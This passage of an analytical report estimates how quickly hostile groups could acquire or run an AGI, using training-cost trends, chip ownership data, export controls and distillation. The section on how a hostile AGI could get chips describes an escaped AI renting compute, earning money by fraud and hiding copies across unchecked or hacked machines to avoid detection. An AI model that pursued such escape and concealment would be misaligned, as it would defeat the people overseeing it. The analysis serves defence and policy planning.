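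In a direct contest, however, even a small lead can be worth a great deal. A trading firm slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. If contests between AIs that attack networks and AIs that guard them work the same way, defenders with a slightly better model could keep winning long after attackers have one nearly as good. Leading companies may also stay dominant after they lose their technical advantage, because their customers find it hard to switch and their size keeps their costs down. That dominance would give them money to spend on defence, but it wouldn't stop a hostile group from training its own model.

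### From a falling cost to a waiting time

If a capability first costs $C$ to train, and the cost falls by a factor of $g$ every year, a group with a budget of $B$ has to wait

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

The table gives the results for four yearly factors, which cover most of the range of current estimates. The second column gives the time for the cost of a capability to fall from 1 billion dollars to 10 million. The last column gives the share of the leader's budget that a rival needs to follow within four weeks.

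| Yearly factor of decline | From 1 billion to 10 million dollars | Wait for a rival with a third of the leader's budget | Budget share needed to follow in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 12 months | 92 percent |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 7 months | 87 percent |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 5 months | 81 percent |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 3 months | 73 percent |

Falling costs alone can therefore produce a window of weeks only if the rival is almost as rich as the leader. A group with a hundredth of the leader's budget has to wait more than a year, even if costs fall at the fastest rate in the table.

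The formula assumes that the group learns about each improvement immediately, has people who can use it, and needs no time for the training run or for failed attempts. Dropping these assumptions would lengthen the wait. The formula also assumes that the group's budget stays the same. If the budget doubled every year, a hundredfold gap at the sixfold rate would close in 1.9 years instead of 2.6.

### How researchers estimate the yearly factor

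An early estimate came from computer vision. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall takes more than eight years.

Language models have improved faster. In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. The estimate describes past progress and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It may also be too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions Whitfill's objection that models with better algorithms also tended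 to have more compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Correcting for this might cut the total about tenfold, which would lower the yearly factor to about 2.2.

A newer estimate relies on a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single score for each model, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score $A$ depends on its training compute $F$ as

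$$A = k \ln F + b,$$

where $k$ is how much the score gains from extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. To find $k$, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share the same algorithms and data. They could then calculate how much of the progress at the frontier came from better algorithms and not from more compute. It was 0.297 points a year, and the average $k$ was 0.168. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of

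$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

This figure is very sensitive to $k$. The Llama 2 models give a factor of about 4 and the Llama 3.1 models about 20, and with statistical error the range is 1 to 50. The cost falls a hundredfold in 14 months if the factor is 50, and never falls if it is 1. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 results, but found no strong reason to exclude them.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a December 2025 analysis by a researcher at MIRI, measures how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. This is closer to what matters for the defence window. For each of 13 levels on a broad index of benchmarks, the researcher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that level, and measured how fast this record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a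 year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels was almost 60-fold. The researcher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

Followers have an advantage over the leader because they know that the goal is achievable, may hear how the leader did it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models show how fast the training compute needed for a given capability can fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on most tests. But it was more expensive to use, because it generates much more text before it answers.

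The catch-up figures are also fragile. The yearly factor for individual levels varies from about 2 to almost 30,000. One critic thought the results were inflated by Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of training compute for their ability. When the researcher removed both models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so this objection mostly fails. Other objections are more serious. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and recent models gain some of their ability by reasoning for longer, which moves part of the compute from training to use. The critic still agreed that a yearly factor of 3 was too low for catching up, and forecast that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

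The right estimate for an AGI depends on whether its developer sells access. If it does, followers can learn from the system's outputs, and a rate of 16 or more is plausible. If the developer keeps the AGI secret, followers have neither the outputs nor proof that an AGI can be built, so a rate nearer 3 or 6 seems more likely.

Several other estimates also fall between 3 and 4 times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading, because some of the estimates concern the cost of training a model and another concerns the cost of running one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

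### Why small developers may gain less

So far we have assumed that $g$ is the same for everyone, whatever their budget. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved a similar share of compute at every size, and together they cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

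The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a fairly low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as efficient at a stricter standard that takes more compute to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the scale of notable models in 2023 and got a total gain from all improvements of about 3,360 times. For a run of only $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain was perhaps 20 times, less than the gain from better chips over ten years. They conclude that large developers have benefited far more from new algorithms than small developers have.

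If this is right, the price of a dangerous capability may fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because new methods save the most when the capability costs around a billion dollars and save less once it is much cheaper. If the cost falls sixfold a year until it reaches 100 million dollars, and threefold a year after that, it takes 3.4 years to fall from 1 billion to 10 million, compared with 2.6 years at a constant sixfold rate.

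The result also somewhat strengthens the case for limits on compute, such as those in the treaty drafted at MIRI. A method that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers who can't do large runs may never notice it. Limits on the size of training runs could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a modern frontier model. The experiments also didn't cover improvements in data or the reasoning methods that developers have introduced since 2023. Ho and colleagues agree that progress might be faster at larger scales, but they didn't have enough data to test this.

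Better data could help small developers more than better model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in model design from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 with improvements in public training data between 2019 and 2025. In this small-scale experiment, most of the progress came from the data, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design hardly mattered. A good collection of text takes skill and computing power to assemble, but anyone can copy it once it is public. A hostile group could therefore benefit from another developer's data without repeating the work.

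### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Hardware improves much more slowly than algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. With no other progress, a hundredfold fall in cost would take almost 18 years. If algorithms stopped improving, chip controls could plausibly keep AGI from small groups for a very long time.

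Progress in algorithms and progress in chips multiply, though. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.3-fold, the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, and it drops from 1 billion to 10 million dollars in 3.4 years, compared with 4.2 from better algorithms alone. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the drop takes 2.2 years instead of 2.6. Export controls might deny a group the cheaper chips, but on these figures that would lengthen its wait by less than a year.

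Bigger budgets at the frontier lengthen the wait much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. If cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.3, spending must grow about 3.8-fold a year. Suppose this continues and the first AGI takes all the money the leader can spend. An AGI that arrives a year later then initially costs 3.8 times as much. With the cost falling 3.9-fold a year, a group with a fixed budget would have to wait about a year longer after the AGI appeared.

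The wait for small groups is getting longer, even though progress in algorithms normally makes AI spread faster. The formula for the wait depends on the ratio between what the leader spent and what the follower can spend, and that ratio is growing. If investors lost patience, or companies ran out of electricity or chips, the ratio would stop growing and the wait would stop getting longer.

### Last year's frontier on a gaming card

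In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, which costs less than 2,500 dollars, can run models that match the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of December 2024, had scored 75 percent. Epoch's finding seems to contradict the idea that a fixed capability takes years to become cheap.

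However, the card's owner didn't have to train the model, because LG paid for the training and then published the weights. The finding therefore shows how soon a person can run a capable model after a rich developer releases one, not how soon that person could build it. If no developer published an AGI's weights, cheap gaming cards would make little difference until a small group could afford to train an AGI itself.

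Epoch notes that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. The comparison used two sets of exam questions, a composite index and users' ratings of chatbots, none of which directly measures whether a model can carry out a long attack on a network. A single card's limited speed also matters if an attack needs many copies of the model working at once.

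The cost of running models on rented hardware has fallen as well. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token (a word or part of a word) at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often use more tokens for each task. A study by Gundlach and others, cited in the MIRI analysis, allowed for this and found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. So a hostile user who already has a capable model can expect to run it more cheaply each year, though the savings will be smaller than the price per token suggests.

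### An AI scientist for a few million dollars

An online essay about the falling cost of AI applies this reasoning to a model whose scientific papers an expert judge could not distinguish from those of human researchers. The author chose this level because such a model could probably also help terrorists with biological weapons. The essay uses Barnett and Besiroglu's estimate that reaching it simply by scaling up language models would take $10^{35}$ FLOP, billions of times the training compute of GPT-4. The author expects a frontier laboratory to be able to afford this by the early 2030s, and the price to fall below 10 million dollars by the end of that decade.

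The author thinks such systems will eventually spread by default, and wants governments to prevent this. Yet these dates leave years in which only a few developers could train one. The essay assumes that a dollar buys about three times as much effective training each year. At that rate, if the first AI scientist costs 10 billion dollars, a version costing 5 million dollars would be possible about seven years later. The wait would be 4.2 years if the yearly increase were sixfold, 2.7 years if it were 16-fold, and almost two years even if it were 60-fold.

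The starting figure of $10^{35}$ FLOP is very uncertain, and the author treats it as an upper bound because people learn to do science from far less reading. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a related extrapolation, and Epoch presents the results as an illustration of what such models predict, not as its considered forecast. The figure affects the date of the first AI scientist more than the length of the wait that follows, because if the leader needs less compute, so does everyone else. The wait becomes much shorter only if the leader reaches the goal without spending most of what it could, as in Byrnes's scenario of a new algorithm that needs very few chips.

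The essay's date for the cheap version may also be too early. The essay assumes that progress reaches its limits after chips improve about 250-fold and algorithms 10,000-fold. At a combined threefold improvement per year from 2023, those gains would be used up by about 2036, so the last part of the fall in cost should take longer than the essay allows.

However, a small group may not have to wait until training fits its budget. Elsewhere in the essay, a start-up raises 110 million dollars in 2035 to train an AI biologist, and hackers steal the weights because the start-up can't afford the security of a large laboratory. If the cost of training fell threefold each year, it would take almost three more years to reach 5 million dollars. Theft saves the attackers that wait, and as the price falls, more developers can afford to train such a model, which gives attackers more targets.

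## Who holds the compute, and how much a malicious AGI would need

Someone who steals an AGI's weights avoids the cost of training, but still needs chips to run the model. Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few American companies, which makes it very hard for anyone else to train an AGI in secret. This concentration does much less to stop a small group from running a stolen or published AGI, because two or three servers can hold even a very large model.

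### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes about 500 AI supercomputers, based on public records. To be included, a system had to be on a single campus and have at least 1 percent of the computing power of the world's largest at the time. Between 2019 and 2025, companies' share of these systems' total computing power rose from 40 to 80 percent, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 percent. A government that wanted millions of friendly AGIs in an emergency would have to get most of its computing power from companies.

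Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from chip sales instead of known sites. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips needed to do as many operations per second. Google owned about 5 million at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a third set of figures, using customs records to estimate where chips have ended up.

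| What the figures count | United States | China | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | about 75 percent | 15 percent | 80 to 90 percent of world capacity |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | over 70 percent, held by five companies | just over 5 percent | Smuggled chips, and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad |
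| Chips by destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72 percent | about 10 percent | Who uses the chips once they arrive |

Estimates of the American share hardly depend on the method, but estimates of the Chinese share vary threefold. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures for known systems as lower bounds, because the figures include only verified systems and China reveals little about its infrastructure. Smuggled chips were probably about 3 percent of the world's total, which would raise the Chinese share of ownership to about 8 percent, or around 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million from the demand for AI services, but admits that this method involves a lot of guesswork.

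Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the combined share of the five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. But they rent many of their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million.

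Roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute, or some 4 million H100-equivalents, belongs to owners that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups as "Other". This share excludes the five companies, China and xAI (about 3 percent). The scattered owners in "Other" may matter more than Google does to a hostile group that needs only a few dozen chips.

### Training takes a data centre, running takes a few servers

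When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips work on the same set of weights and constantly exchange results. A builder with too few chips has to wait longer, and the wait soon becomes hopeless. At $10^{15}$ operations per second for each chip, a group that repeated GPT-4's training run on 24 H100s would need

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{24 \times 10^{15}} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 26 \text{ years}.$$

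xAI's Colossus, the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and a theoretical maximum of $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second. At that speed it could do the same training in 28 hours. The largest sites have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and puts Colossus 2 in Tennessee at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

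Electricity may eventually limit this growth. If the trend Pilz and colleagues measured continues, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost 200 billion dollars and draw as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect that companies may respond by splitting training runs between several sites. Better methods for doing so would also make scattered chips more useful to a secret builder, who would still need just as much computation.

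Running a finished model is different because the work divides easily. Each copy can do its own task without waiting for the others, so a group with a thousandth of a laboratory's chips can run about a thousandth as many copies. The minimum is enough memory to hold the weights. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights that each take half a byte, this is

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ terabytes}.$$

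In July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of a model of this size, Kimi K3. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the total as 2.8 trillion weights. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, called it the world's largest open-weight model. Alibaba also previewed a model of similar size, with 2.4 trillion weights, in the same week (Tunguz, 2026). Kimi K3's files are slightly bigger than calculated, about 1.56 terabytes, because some of the weights take more than half a byte.

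AI servers usually hold eight chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the memory of NVIDIA's recent chips, which we can use to calculate how many servers a malicious AGI would need.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Memory of an eight-chip server | Servers needed for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 gigabytes | 640 gigabytes | 3 |
| H200 | 141 gigabytes | 1,128 gigabytes | 2 |
| B200 | 180 gigabytes | 1,440 gigabytes | 2 |

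People outside the company have already shrunk the model further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of the weights in 2.5 bits each and runs on a single server with eight H200s. This kind of compression usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

This much compute is not expensive by the standards of organised crime. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) describes a smuggler's order of servers with 2,400 H100s for 120 million dollars, or 50,000 dollars a chip. At that price, the 24 chips for Kimi K3 would cost 1.2 million dollars. Renting is cheaper for a short attack. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per chip per hour, the group would pay about 1,700 dollars a day.

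### How many copies each side could run

Three servers can do much more than hold one conversation, because many copies of the model can share the stored weights. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each token, and each of those takes about two operations. Twenty-four H100s could therefore produce at most

$$\frac{24 \times 10^{15}}{2 \times 1.04 \times 10^{11}} \approx 115{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}.$$

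In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they reach a tenth of the maximum, they can run about 230 copies that each write 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person can type.

OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products and the other half for research and training. Half of what it had at the end of the year, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, could run more than 8 million copies of a model like Kimi K3. They would outnumber the small group by about 36,000 to one.

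The group could still be dangerous. Suppose the model were an AGI and each copy worked day and night at the speed of a skilled person. In a year, 230 copies would work about 2 million hours, as much as 1,000 full-time employees. Few criminal gangs have ever had that many skilled programmers, and this group would get the equivalent for the price of some servers.

How much compute is enough depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants advice on growing a known virus needs only one copy, and will probably be limited by laboratory skill or materials long before compute. A thousand AI workers are plenty for an attack on one company's network. In fraud, the number of victims rises with the number of copies, so a group with few chips does limited damage. An attempt to seize power would need the most compute, because the attacker would have to fight off millions of defending copies until it won.

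### If an AGI has to think for a long time

The calculation assumes that an AGI needs no more compute to run than Kimi K3. It may need much more, because an AGI could rely heavily on test-time compute, the computation a model uses for each answer. If the first AGI reaches human level only by thinking at great length, its weights could be of little use to most people who download them.

If an hour of skilled human work takes the AGI 100 times as many tokens as in the example, the group's servers do the work of ten people instead of a thousand. If it takes 10,000 times as many, they need ten years to do one person-year of work, while OpenAI's half-fleet still does the work of about 3,600 people. At that rate, only a laboratory would have an AGI in practice, even if a thief had the same weights.

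Pruet and colleagues say it is an open question whether a country's inference compute will shape its economic growth and military strength. By their rough estimate, the United States has more than five million AI chips. Running the best reasoning models, these chips could write several times as much text in a day as there is in all the books in history. They add that nobody yet knows how to turn so much output into national power. If laboratories learn how, a few stolen copies will be much less threatening relative to what the laboratories can do.

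The shortage would be temporary. Suppose an AGI costs 1,000 times more to run than a small group can afford. If the price of running a given capability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, as it has recently, the group would have to wait three to four years. If the price fell only because chips improved, with 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, the group would have to wait 26 years.

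Counting operations may also understate how fast the supply is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because newer chips also have faster memory and better connections, which help run models but aren't included in a count of operations. Most of the new capacity goes to large companies, but anyone who rents a newer chip gets the benefit.

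Public-key cryptography went through a similar wait. It lets strangers exchange secret messages. Each person publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message to them, and keeps private the key that unlocks it. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a practical version, now called RSA after their initials. Anyone could read how it worked, but RSA requires arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long, and the personal computers of the time were too slow to do this comfortably. Consumers didn't have fast enough machines until the early 1990s, and the company set up to sell RSA nearly went bankrupt in the meantime. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let people use RSA on their own computers.

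So a public method can stay out of ordinary people's reach for more than a decade when it needs a lot of computation. Slow hardware delayed the spread of RSA, but so did a US patent and the government's restrictions on exporting encryption software. Governments and large firms never had to wait for the hardware, because they had powerful computers from the start, just as a state with its own data centres could run a published AGI on the first day. Cryptographers in 1980 also could not rent a supercomputer by the hour. Cloud computing now makes that possible, which removes much of the wait for anyone who needs the machine only briefly.

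### How a hostile AGI could get chips

Unlike a would-be builder, an AGI that escapes from its developer already has the capability but has no hardware of its own, so it must rent chips, buy them or break into someone else's data centre. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that breaking in is a realistic way to gain a first foothold.

A lack of money might not limit a malicious AGI for long. At the assumed rent of 3 dollars an hour, the 230 copies in the example cost about 7.50 dollars a day each. A copy as good as a skilled worker could earn that in well under an hour, by honest remote work or by fraud, and use the profit to rent more chips. If each copy has to think 100 times as long, it costs 750 dollars a day, and growth becomes much harder to pay for.

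The tighter limit is probably finding chips whose owners do not check who is using them or why. Concentrated ownership helps defenders here, because if the five largest owners checked their customers' identities and looked for suspicious use, they would cover 71 percent of the world's AI compute. An AGI that stayed small, for example by running on 24 H100s (about a millionth of the world's supply), could still hide on the remaining owners' chips or behind a company that looked legitimate.

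A larger population would be easier to notice. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 24 chips use as much electricity as 30 households, too little to attract attention in an ordinary office building. A thousandth of the world's AI compute, 20,000 H100s, could run about 190,000 copies but would need 30 megawatts, as much as 25,000 households. If those chips were all in one place, the power company would know. The AGI could avoid this by spreading its copies over many rented or hacked machines, but each additional owner might notice something odd.

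Smuggling into China gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines evidence of chips that left legitimate supply chains with evidence from sellers inside China. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling.

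If a rogue AI acquired that many chips, it could run over 6 million copies, nearly as many as OpenAI in the example. That is close to a worst case, because the smugglers had customers with billions of dollars and a country in which reselling the chips was legal, while every government would have reason to hunt for a rogue AI's hardware. The bottom end of the market is more relevant to a small group. It included a merchant with 60 older chips, a college student with six, and a vendor whose customers ordered 200 to 300 at a time. One order of that size would be enough for about ten installations of Kimi K3.

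### What export controls have and have not done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules set limits on both computing performance and the speed of connections between chips. As ChinaTalk explains, NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the banned chips but had slower connections. A year later the US government restricted those too. NVIDIA then designed the weaker H20. The US government stopped its sale to China for three months in 2025 and then allowed it again, after which China limited imports of the chip.

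In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls, and officials can now approve sales to China of chips up to the level of NVIDIA's H200 case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them would increase China's computing power by roughly half. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of three million, which would give China more than it could make for itself until at least 2028. It is not clear how many chips will arrive, since approval is not automatic.

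China's own chips cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, which Chinese firms make in small quantities. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would reach only about 11 percent of NVIDIA's.

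Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute. If both sites kept their chips busy 40 percent of the time, a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take 26 days at Colossus 2 and almost a year at Horinger. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

Yet Chinese developers have built strong models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing browser attacks. Imported chips explain part of this. In mid-2025 CNAS found only two models developed exclusively in China that had been trained on Chinese chips. Domestic hardware has become more useful since. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. The delivery company Meituan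 claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. In April Epoch AI noted that American rules generally permitted them to rent computing power abroad. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a report by the investment firm Wing, the American government extended its licensing requirements to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in other countries on 31 May. Wing describes this as a limit on new purchases, so renting from a foreign owner may still be possible.

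In the formula for the defence window, then, export controls mostly delay rebuilding, and they protect much less after a theft. With 2 million H100-equivalents, China could run about 19 million copies of a stolen AGI that needed as little compute to run as Kimi K3. The real number would be lower, because Huawei's chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest and their owners already use them for other work. The United States could run several times as many copies, but even a few million would give a hostile state plenty of skilled labour. Controls designed for data centres would also hardly affect a gang that needs only three servers.

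## How algorithms and weights leave the leading developer

A gang with three servers still needs an AGI to run on them. The gang could steal the weights, or download them if a developer publishes them. A company or government with many more chips could rebuild the system from its methods, or train its own model on the AGI's answers. The AGI might also escape without anyone's help.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Compute still needed | Speed so far |
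|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, published or rediscovered | The knowledge to build a similar model | A full training run, plus experiments | 4.3 months from OpenAI's o1-preview to DeepSeek R1 |
| Distillation | Part of the model's ability | A smaller training run | One developer began copying a new Claude model within a day |
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Enough to run it | Too few known cases to tell |
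| Open release | The whole model | Enough to run it | Two weeks after the launch of GLM-5.3 |
| Escape | Nobody receives it, because the system acts for itself | Chips it can rent or seize | Agents broke out of a test in July 2026, but apparently still ran on OpenAI's chips |

### Methods that others publish or rediscover

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later, and R1 matched several benchmark scores that o1-preview had reached first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of the full o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

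Secrecy gained OpenAI so little time partly because outsiders could see the central idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives reasoning models as an example of a method that outsiders can easily notice and reconstruct. Anyone who used o1-preview could see that longer reasoning gave better answers. A subtle improvement to the training process might leave no such sign. Some methods therefore give their inventor an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

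Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a later version of the protein model, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

Even a follower who learned every method on the first day would still have to train a model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long the training run might last, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Copying methods alone is therefore unlikely to shorten the window to weeks, unless the follower is already partway through a suitable run. Followers have also still had to do their own research. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, still use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models.

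Small groups, which can't afford the first stage of training, gain most from methods for improving a finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of these methods are cheap enough for small teams, or even individuals, to apply to models anyone can download. Training after the first stage can improve a model substantially. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 but scored 66.9 on a coding test called DeepSWE, up from 46.2. Z.ai reported those scores itself, and it has far more chips and engineers than a small group has.

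Methods are hard to guard because they are compact. Experts at a RAND workshop said some of the most important ideas, such as the transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call. The report lists 44 ways in which methods can leak or be stolen, many involving people rather than computers. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few employees know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer might need isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work to keep methods from the most capable states, and some of these measures would take government help and years to prepare.

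These precautions could shorten the window by slowing the leader's research. If they slow it by a fifth, the leader loses about 2.4 months of progress each year, so the precautions lengthen the window only if they hold the follower back by more than that.

### Whether distillation can carry a follower past the leader

Distillation gives a follower examples of what the leader's model can do, but doesn't show how the leader built it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting such examples from Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to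 that model within 24 hours.

Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. That would be about 7,700 tokens per exchange. If their exchanges were the same length, Moonshot would have collected 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.2 billion. On these rough figures, MiniMax and Moonshot had plenty of text for distillation, but DeepSeek would have needed more to copy Claude's general reasoning this way.

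Anthropic can tell from its records who sent the requests, but not how much a rival's model improved as a result. The company also competes with the three developers, and it supports export controls on chips and says its findings justify them. It argues that the developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models, and that distilling those models at scale takes advanced chips.

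Epoch AI says the evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. It guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold, which is roughly the gap in compute between the leaders and many Chinese and open-model developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

This is still enough to shorten the window considerably. Take a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, the follower can afford to match the leader's model after about 15 months. If distillation also cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold, and the wait falls to

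$$\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 6} \approx 0.5 \text{ years}.$$

So distillation shortens the wait by about nine months in this example. The calculation leaves out training time. If we used one of the faster estimates of how quickly followers catch up, we would count distillation twice, because those estimates already include it.

Distillation is much less likely to help a follower overtake the leader, because the student learns from what the teacher can already do and the leader can keep its best model to itself. Reasoning also usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, so the follower still has to do some of that training. Epoch AI concludes that a follower can overtake only by finding better methods of its own, though catching up cheaply would leave it better placed to try. The defence window still closes once a hostile developer has an AGI of its own, even if that developer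 never overtakes the leader.

Narrow skills are easier to copy than broad ones. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion weights, the small model still scored 84 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97, but it scored only 34 percent on doctoral-level science questions where R1 scored 72. A terrorist who wants help with a single task might therefore need only a small distilled model. An AGI is broad by definition, so distilling one should take a much larger model and more compute.

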